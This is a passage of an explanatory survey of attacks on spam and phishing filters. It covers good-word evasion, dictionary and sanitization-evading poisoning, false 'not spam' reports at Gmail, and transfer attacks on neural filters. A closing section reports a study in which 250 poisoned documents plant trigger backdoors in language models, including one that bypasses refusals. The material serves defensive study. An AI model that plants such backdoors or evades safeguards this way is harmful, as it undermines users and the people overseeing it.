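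In a preliminary experiment, they used 5,000 recent messages for retraining and another 5,000 for testing. They padded each spam message with random words from a list of 1,000 good words until it got through, and left it unpadded if 100 words weren't enough. The good words came from their attacks that use feedback from the filter. The table shows how much less spam each filter blocked than it had before the attack:

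| Filter and word list | Loss before retraining | Loss after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes, first good words found | 62.5% | −0.02% |
| Naive Bayes, strongest good words | 87.2% | −1.4% |
| Maxent, first good words found | 99.8% | −0.3% |
| Maxent, strongest good words | 99.9% | 0.15% |

A negative loss means the retrained filter blocked more spam than the original did before the attack. The recovery is impressive, especially for maxent, which had let nearly everything through.

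The conditions favored the defender, though. The spammer kept using the same list after the filter had learned it. Lowd and Meek also gave the recent messages extra weight by copying them up to 100 times, and chose the number of copies that gave the best results on the test data. They "assume (and hope!)" that filters can retrain faster than spammers can find new words. A spammer who relies on feedback may need thousands of test messages to build a new list, but one with several public corpora can download another and count its words, although the resulting list will be weaker.

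Each retraining also gives an attacker another chance to poison the filter, and giving recent mail extra weight increases the effect of each new poisoned message. If the defender copies each recent message 100 times, one dictionary message changes the word counts almost as much as the 101 messages in Nelson and colleagues' attack.

Even if no one poisons the training data, the filter learns to associate ordinary words with spam. Lowd and Meek's figures cover only the spam that the retrained filters blocked, so they don't show whether the filters also blocked more legitimate mail.

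RONI could screen the new training mail, but it may interfere with retraining. The filter needs to be retrained on spam padded with good words, but such spam is also likely to make RONI's small test filter mislabel ham, so RONI may reject it.

A filter could instead anticipate the attack. Dalvi and colleagues (2004) designed one that assumes spammers have disguised their messages in the best possible way and adjusts its scores accordingly. Lowd and Meek object that this assumes an unrealistic attacker, who knows everything about the original filter but doesn't know that it has changed. Nelson adds that if spammers don't disguise their messages at all, the adjusted filter makes mistakes that the original would not have made. The filter also isn't designed for a spammer with a surrogate corpus, whose disguises will be good but not the best possible.

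### Poison that looks ordinary

Defenders can also remove unusual messages before training, which researchers call data sanitization. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, tested five automatic ways of finding them. The defender removes messages that

- are far from the average message of their class (spam or ham);
- are far from that average along the line between the two classes;
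- fit badly with a classifier trained on all the data;
- don't follow the main patterns of variation in the data;
- have no close neighbours.

In each case, the defender removed the most unusual 5% of each class.

For text, testing a message's distance from the average works much like limiting its length. If each word counts as present or absent, the distance grows roughly with the square root of the number of words, so it is about 17 for an ordinary message of 287 words and about 300 for a list of 90,000. A message containing a whole dictionary would therefore almost certainly fail the test.

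Koh and colleagues designed three attacks that pass all five tests. In two of them, the attacker first chooses a decoy, a classifier that gets a lot of genuine mail wrong. The attacker then looks for poisoned messages that would make the defender's training produce a similar classifier, considering only those close enough to the class averages. These messages fit the decoy well, so they don't look like errors once the defender has trained on them. The attacker also makes many near-copies of a few messages, so that each one has close neighbours.

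Koh and colleagues prove that for two common kinds of linear classifier, an attacker who can achieve a result with many different messages can also achieve it with copies of just two, one in each class. The proof assumes that the limits on what the defender accepts are fixed and have a suitable shape. Removing exact duplicates wouldn't stop this attack, because the attacker can vary each copy slightly.

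*Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Sanitization Defenses* describes attacks on a spam filter, a linear SVM trained on 4,137 messages from a collection based on the Enron mail. Adding 3% poisoned messages, or about 124, raised the error rate from 3% to 24%, even against the most effective of the five defences tested. The fastest attack took 27 seconds to find poison that raised the error to 17%. Older attacks, which were not designed to evade defences, failed against these five.

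### What is left when the attacker has only a surrogate

The attacker in these experiments saw the clean training set and the test messages, knew how the defender trained the classifier, and could label the poison as either class. A spammer usually sees neither set of messages, and their mail enters training only as spam. The result about two messages requires one in each class, so it doesn't apply directly to spammers.

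Koh and colleagues tested attackers who were wrong about the defender's training method by varying the strength of regularisation, replacing exact training with a single quick pass through the data, and changing the loss function. Most of the attacks still did a lot of damage, but the defence that removes messages the classifier fits badly became much more effective when the quick pass or the new loss function changed the classifier. Koh and colleagues conclude that getting past this defence depends especially on predicting the defender's classifier correctly.

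The experiments didn't give the attacker different data, but the result suggests that the same defence would probably still work best, because an attacker who trains on a surrogate corpus also predicts the wrong classifier. The tests based on class averages are likely to be weaker. An attacker can estimate an average over thousands of messages fairly easily from similar mail, and can allow for error by staying well inside the limits. Choosing a decoy is harder, since a classifier that does badly on the surrogate mail may do less badly on the victim's.

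The same change can make a filter harder to evade but easier to poison. When Lowd and Meek regularised their maxent filter more strongly, spammers needed 60% to 100% more good words to get past it, because the filter relied less on a few very strong words. When Koh and colleagues increased regularisation, poisoning generally did more damage against a defence that screens messages by their distance from the average. A strongly regularised classifier is less able to fit both the poisoned and the genuine messages, so it makes more mistakes on genuine mail.

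## Do these attacks threaten the filters in use today?

SpamBayes classifies a message only by its tokens and learns from the mail of one person or organisation. Many current filters also check where a message came from, and the largest ones learn from the reports of millions of users. A dictionary attack does much less damage to a filter like that. But a filter that learns from users' reports also learns from the reports spammers submit, and Google has described organised attempts to exploit this.

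### When the word score can't decide alone

SpamAssassin, which had a new release in August 2025, runs many tests on each message. Each test that matches adds or subtracts points, and the message counts as spam if its total reaches a threshold. Many of the tests are hand-written patterns. Others look up the sending server or linked websites on public blocklists, or compare the message with a shared database of known spam.

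Some tests check the sender's identity. SPF (Sender Policy Framework) shows whether the owner of a domain has authorised the server that sent the message, and DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail) verifies a digital signature from the domain. A spammer can pass both with their own domain, but not easily with the domain of the victim's bank.

The learned word score is only one of the tests. Suppose the threshold is 5 points and the word score is worth anything from −2 (clearly ham) to +3.5 (clearly spam). Even an attack that moves the word score from one extreme to the other changes the outcome for only some messages:

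| Message | Points from other tests | Attack | Total before | Total after | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ham from an established sender | 0 | poisoning | −2 | 3.5 | still delivered |
| Ham from a badly configured server | 2 | poisoning | 0 | 5.5 | now blocked |
| Spam with a blocklisted link | 8 | good words | 11.5 | 6 | still blocked |
| Spam from a new domain | 2 | good words | 5.5 | 0 | now delivered |

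With these settings, poisoning can block a legitimate message only if the other tests have already given it at least 1.5 points. If 5% of the victim's ham scores that high, even the largest dictionary attack can't block more than that 5%, whereas SpamBayes misclassified more than a third. Users can also list senders whose mail SpamAssassin should never treat as spam, which protects mail from regular correspondents. A focused attack on mail from a new bidder for a contract is more likely to succeed, because nobody has listed the bidder yet.

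SpamAssassin's other tests, such as blocklists, limit the damage from poisoning, but they don't keep attack messages out of the training data. People usually train SpamAssassin's word scores by giving it a folder of spam and a folder of legitimate mail, or ham. An attack message that a blocklist catches may still end up in the spam folder, and the filter then learns its words.

### Layers that don't read the text

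A large online service can also watch how its users behave. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) describes four layers that a spammer on Facebook has to get through. The first looks for signs that a script is posting instead of a person. The second checks whether the account is fake or stolen, and the third checks whether it behaves unlike a normal user's, for instance by acting too fast. Only the fourth looks mainly at content, and it is the layer that uses the kind of neural network researchers usually attack.

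Facebook's layers make it much harder for spammers to learn from the filter's responses. Lowd and Meek's search for good words took thousands of test messages, and Facebook's first layer is partly meant to stop such repeated testing. A blocked spammer can't tell which layer blocked the post, and the same post may get different responses at different times.

A surrogate classifier trained on similar text imitates only the fourth layer, so it can't predict whether a post will get through the other three, however closely its training text matches Facebook's.

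Mail services can't copy this design entirely, because Facebook controls every account that posts on it, while a mail service has to accept messages from servers it knows nothing about. Sender reputation and authentication serve some of the same purposes, but they rely on less information about the sender.

### False "not spam" reports at Gmail

*Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018) describes Gmail's filter as a combination of a reputation system, a large linear classifier, a deep learning classifier (a neural network with many layers) and "a few other secret techniques". Gmail also operates at a much larger scale than the SpamBayes experiments. *Lessons learned while protecting Gmail* (Bursztein, Lidzborski and Eranti) reported more than 900 million users and hundreds of billions of messages a week in about 2016. Gmail's filter has probably changed a good deal since then.

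According to Bursztein, some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly try to mislead Gmail's classifier by reporting huge amounts of spam as "not spam". He counts at least four large-scale attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018.

Huang and colleagues thought spammers could poison a webmail filter so that it admits spam. The spammer sends their own spam to accounts they control and labels it as ham. They don't need a surrogate corpus, because the poison comes from the mail they want delivered.

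Bursztein doesn't say whether any of the four attempts worked. He does recommend three safeguards to anyone building such a system:

- Limit how much of the training data can come from a small group of users or internet addresses.
- Run the new classifier alongside the old one on the same traffic before release, and see how much has changed.
- Keep a "golden" set of known attacks and normal content that every new classifier must label correctly.

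The first safeguard makes accounts the main cost of an attack. If a service trains on 100 million reports and accepts at most ten from each user, a spammer would need about 100,000 accounts to supply 1% of the reports. Bursztein notes that limits of this kind have created a busy black market in accounts, so a spammer with enough money could buy that many. A spammer who only wants to change the score of one rare feature, such as a new domain name, may need far fewer reports.

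The golden set works a little like RONI, except that it is used to test only the finished classifier instead of each message. This takes much less computation and can reveal damage from thousands of messages that each do very little harm. But it doesn't show which messages caused the damage, and it can only reveal mistakes on the kinds of mail in the set.

Attackers also use reports to get legitimate content blocked. Bursztein's examples come from outside email. In 2017, a group of users of the forum 4chan left thousands of one-star ratings for CNN's app, and a post on a black market discussed how to "use Google" to take out a competitor. A business could similarly get enough people to report a rival's newsletter as spam, which would achieve the aim of a focused attack without the attacker having to guess any words.

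### What attackers are known to have done

Bursztein also describes an older attempt at evasion. A spammer discovered that Gmail displayed only the last of several similar attachments, and filled a hidden one with the names of reputable websites. This is a good-word attack that uses domain names as the good words, and the spammer could have taken them from any public list of popular websites. Bursztein again doesn't report how much spam got through.

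Apruzzese and colleagues tried to find out whether real attackers use the gradient methods that dominate research. They first searched a public database of more than 1,600 reports of AI failures. The keyword "evasion" returned two results, and "adversarial machine learning" returned six.

The researchers then studied a security company's commercial detector for phishing pages, which imitate a company's website to steal passwords. The detector uses image classifiers to recognise logos and login forms. In July 2022 it analysed hundreds of thousands of pages and gave uncertain results for 9,174. Two of the researchers went through about 4,600 of these until they found 100 that might be deliberate attempts at evasion. The other 4,500 were unlike anything in the training data, for instance because a company had a new logo.

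The 100 pages used simple tricks. Twenty-five showed the company's name in a different style, 23 had a blurred logo, 20 had a cropped one, and 16 left out the company's name. Phishers have used some of these tricks for decades, and none requires a surrogate classifier.

This is good evidence that simple methods are common, but weaker evidence that sophisticated ones are rare, because the sample contains only pages that left the detector uncertain. If an attacker had used a surrogate to push a page well past the threshold, as several of the studies on transfer recommend, the detector would have classified the page as legitimate with high confidence and no analyst would have looked at it. Apruzzese and colleagues also accept that nobody can tell from a finished page how its maker designed it. In slides for a 2023 talk, they answered "We cannot prove it (yet)" to the question of whether real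 attackers compute gradients.

In a 2021 competition, contestants who could freely test seven phishing detectors had to alter ten phishing pages so that the detectors would accept them, without changing how the pages looked. Four teams got all ten pages past all seven detectors. The winners, two scientists from the security company Kaspersky, had planned to use the detectors' answers to build a copy of them, but that would have taken too many queries, and the contest ranked tied teams by how few queries they made. They used their knowledge of web pages instead and needed only 320 queries.

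The number of queries was a poor measure of effort, though. The winners submitted their last entry after 42 days, while one person working alone finished in 12 days with 608 queries. A spammer paid by results might well prefer the faster approach. The winners' reason for giving up on a copy also wouldn't apply to a spammer with a surrogate corpus, who can train a surrogate classifier without querying the target.

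Here is what these cases establish:

| Case | Type of attack | Recorded outcome |
|---|---|---|
| False "not spam" reports to Gmail, 2017–2018 | poisoning | not stated |
| Reputable domains hidden in spam to Gmail | evasion | not stated |
| 100 phishing pages, July 2022 | evasion | the detector was uncertain and passed them to analysts |
| Phishing competition, 2021 | evasion | complete success for four teams, with unlimited testing |

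Attackers have tried to poison a major mail filter, but there is no documented case of them succeeding. The clearest success is an evasion attack from a contest.

Later work in neighbouring fields describes attackers in much the same way. *You Don’t Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023), a survey, finds limited evidence of real attacks and argues that many of the threats don't justify making classifiers robust. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), on detecting network intrusions, still cites Apruzzese and colleagues on the lack of concrete evidence of gradient attacks. It considers simple, blind changes the most practical attack because they require no knowledge of the detector and no queries. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) suggests that an attacker could make random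 changes and keep the best instead of using gradients.

The lack of evidence is only partly reassuring, because a mail service has little reason to announce that somebody has poisoned its filter, and the filter classifies a successful evasion as ordinary mail. Google's *Challenges faced while training an AI to combat abuse* tells designers to assume that attackers will get past the classifier at some point, and to watch for a sudden rise in user reports.

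### Six neural filters and the Enron mail

Laboratory tests show that neural filters are easy to fool when the attacker can see their scores. Hotoğlu, Sen and Can (2025), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of Adversarial Attacks against Spam Filters*, attacked six of them:

- a dense network, in which every unit connects to every unit in the next layer;
- a convolutional network (CNN), which looks for short sequences of words;
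- an LSTM, which reads the words in order and keeps a running memory of them;
- an LSTM with an attention layer, which gives some words more weight than others;
- a transformer, which relates every word to every other word;
- DistilBERT, a small public transformer that its makers had already trained on general text.

They trained and tested the filters on three public collections: SpamAssassin's archive, mail based on the Enron corpus, and the TREC corpus of 2007. The attacker couldn't see inside a filter but could get its spam score for any text. In the most effective attack, the attacker asked the LSTM filter to score each word on its own, and used the resulting list to choose which words to change, up to 3% of the words in the corpus. The table gives the accuracy of each filter on the Enron mail:

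| Filter | No attack | Chosen words deleted | Chosen words made unrecognisable | Chosen words replaced by synonyms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 98.6% | 65.4% | 55.4% | 96.3% |
| Dense | 98.4% | 79.6% | 81.1% | 96.8% |
| CNN | 98.9% | 77.6% | 88.8% | 97.1% |
| LSTM with attention | 99.1% | 80.5% | 76.3% | 97.4% |
| Transformer | 97.2% | 85.7% | 85.6% | 96.6% |
| DistilBERT | 97.3% | 81.3% | 55.4% | 93.8% |

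The word list came from the LSTM, so the other five rows show how well an attack built on a surrogate transfers to other filters. Deleting the chosen words lowered the LSTM's accuracy by 33 percentage points and the other filters' accuracy by 12 to 21 points, so between a third and two thirds of the effect transferred. Making the words unrecognisable harmed DistilBERT as much as the LSTM, leaving both only slightly better than a filter that gives every message the same label.

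However, all six filters had trained on the same mail, so the experiment tests a surrogate with the wrong design but exactly the right data. A real spammer is more likely to have a surrogate that matches the filter's design but was trained on different mail. Most mail services also wouldn't reveal the score for every word, since they show only which folder a message went to.

Replacing words with synonyms had little effect, partly because many of the chosen words had no synonyms. But it is the only one of the three changes that reliably preserves a message's meaning. If a spammer deletes the words that make an advertisement look like spam, the advertisement may no longer sell anything, and Hotoğlu and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to check whether an altered email is still spam. They also designed their attacks to change words in ham, which a spammer can't edit.

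The test closest to a good-word attack added one sentence from ham to each spam message. Five of the six filters stayed above 91% accuracy. The results table gives 59% for the CNN, but the text describes all the filters as highly resistant to this attack, so the figure may be a mistake. Another row in the same table, for DistilBERT, is identical to a row for the dense network. Adding a single sentence is also a weak test, since spammers in earlier studies added a hundred words or more.

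### Email from a different source

Hotoğlu and colleagues also had GPT-3.5, a large language model from OpenAI, write 500 spam and 500 legitimate emails. They gave these to the filters that had trained on the Enron mail:

| Filter | Accuracy on AI-written email |
|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 71.0% |
| LSTM | 45.6% |
| LSTM with attention | 39.8% |
| Transformer | 39.6% |
| CNN | 39.5% |
| Dense | 32.2% |

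The five filters without prior training did worse than chance. Hotoğlu and colleagues treat this as an attack that requires no knowledge of the filter. But the researchers had asked for typical spam and typical office mail on a range of topics, not for emails written to evade filters.

The filters had probably learned differences between Enron's mail and the spam in that collection that don't hold elsewhere. The test changed the writer, the period and the subject matter together, so it can't show that AI-written spam is especially hard to catch. A control with recent email written by people would have helped separate these effects. The result does show that a training corpus can be a poor guide to the mail a filter will receive. Attackers have a similar problem, since a surrogate corpus may not resemble the filter's training data.

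The study covers only evasion, so it doesn't show how a neural filter would respond to a dictionary attack. The five networks that Hotoğlu and colleagues trained from scratch process at most 350 tokens of a message, so an attacker who wanted each of 90,000 newsgroup words to appear in 101 messages would have to send about 26,000 messages instead of 101. A neural network also doesn't give each word a separate score, so it might learn from a list of unrelated words only that such lists are spam.

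### What a public pretrained model gives an attacker

DistilBERT did far better than the others on unfamiliar email, probably because it was trained on so much other text before any email. This is why designers like to start from a pretrained model and then fine-tune it, or train it further, on their own examples. Bursztein recommends reusing pretrained models or public datasets for new products that have no data yet.

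An attacker can download the same model and get the target filter's design, the way it splits text into tokens, and the weights it had before fine-tuning. The model contains none of the victim's mail, but the attacker can fine-tune a copy on a surrogate corpus.

The geometry of linear classifiers gives a rough idea of how much this could help. Suppose the direction in which a message must change to fool the target has two parts: **u**, which comes from the pretrained model, and **v**, which comes from the victim's mail. The attacker's copy shares **u** but has a different second part, equally long and unrelated to **v**. If both second parts are also unrelated to **u**, the cosine between the two directions is

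cosine = ‖**u**‖² / ( ‖**u**‖² + ‖**v**‖² )

If the shared part is twice as long as the private one, the cosine is 0.8, and the attacker has to change a message 1.25 times as much as somebody with full knowledge. If the shared part is half as long, the cosine is 0.2 and the factor rises to five. Fine-tuning on a few thousand messages probably leaves more of the pretrained model intact than fine-tuning on millions, so a small organisation's filter may be easier to imitate than Gmail's. Hotoğlu and colleagues didn't test this, because they never used one copy of DistilBERT to attack another.

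A pretrained model also changes how the attacker's copy handles names that are missing from the attacker's corpus, such as "Lindqvist". DistilBERT splits an unfamiliar name into shorter pieces it knows, so the copy still responds to the name. That response may be wrong, since a filter can learn that Lindqvist is the accountant only from the victim's mail.

### 250 poisoned documents

Training a model on the public web also gives attackers a new place to put poison. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) studies how much poison it takes to plant a backdoor in a large language model. A backdoor is a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular phrase, called the trigger. In the main experiment, the trigger was meant to make the model produce gibberish.

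Souly and colleagues trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Larger models got more text, as is usual. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set, and judged the attack successful if the trigger made the model's output far less predictable.

The attack worked on models of every size with 250 poisoned documents, but failed with 100. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and only 0.00016% of the largest model's. The larger models had seen more than 20 times as much clean text, but this made almost no difference.

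The researchers also trained models of the same size on half or twice the usual amount of clean text, again with little effect, so the larger models' greater ability to learn can't be the whole explanation. They tried only three amounts of poison, so the minimum could still have risen with model size, from just over 100 poisoned documents to nearly 250. Even so, it would have grown much more slowly than the amount of clean text.

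Fine-tuning gave a similar result. Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a public model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests except when they contained a trigger. The attack's success depended far more on the number of poisoned examples than on their share of the training data, even when the number of harmless examples rose from 1,000 to 100,000. GPT-3.5 Turbo behaved much the same way. Without the trigger, the poisoned Llama model still refused harmful requests and did about as well as before on standard tests.

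### Why a trigger doesn't need the victim's words

A dictionary attack has to include words that other people will use, and outweigh what the filter has already learned about those words. An attacker who uses a trigger writes both the poison and the later message that contains the trigger, so they can choose a phrase that nobody else uses. They don't need to know anything about the victim's mail.

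Under SpamBayes' formulas, the supplier's name in the earlier example needed 16 attack messages before the filter treated it as a sign of spam. If the filter had trained on a million messages instead of 10,000, with the name equally common, the name would have needed about 1,500, because more clean messages would have contained it and counted as evidence that it was legitimate. A word that has never appeared before needs one attack message in both cases, because no clean mail contains it.

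A language model doesn't count words this way, but the same reasoning may explain part of what Souly and colleagues found. Their result therefore doesn't imply that 250 messages would be enough for a dictionary attack on a large mail service.

Nelson's pseudospam attack is the closest thing to a backdoor in a spam filter, with the spam campaign's headers as the trigger. The attack depends on the poison being labeled as ham, which false "not spam" reports would accomplish. A golden set probably wouldn't reveal such a backdoor, because none of its messages would contain the trigger. RONI would probably miss it for the same reason.

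Souly and colleagues didn't test spam filters, but their experiment with harmful requests comes closest, since refusing a request unless it contains a trigger is much like blocking a message unless it contains one. When they enlarged the training data, however, they added only harmless examples and kept the number of refused harmful requests equal to the number of poisoned examples. A mail service that collects more mail also collects more correctly labeled spam, which might make a backdoor harder to plant, although that spam, like the refused requests, wouldn't contain the trigger.

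An attacker could instead try to poison the pretrained model that a filter is built on. One person could easily publish 250 documents on the web, but the model's developers would have to collect them for training. The backdoor would then have to survive everything the developers and the filter's designers did to the model afterwards. Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor, but they didn't test whether one would survive the full training that developers give a model before release. The backdoor would also have to affect how the model labels email, and one that makes the model produce gibberish has no obvious effect on whether a message goes to the spam folder.
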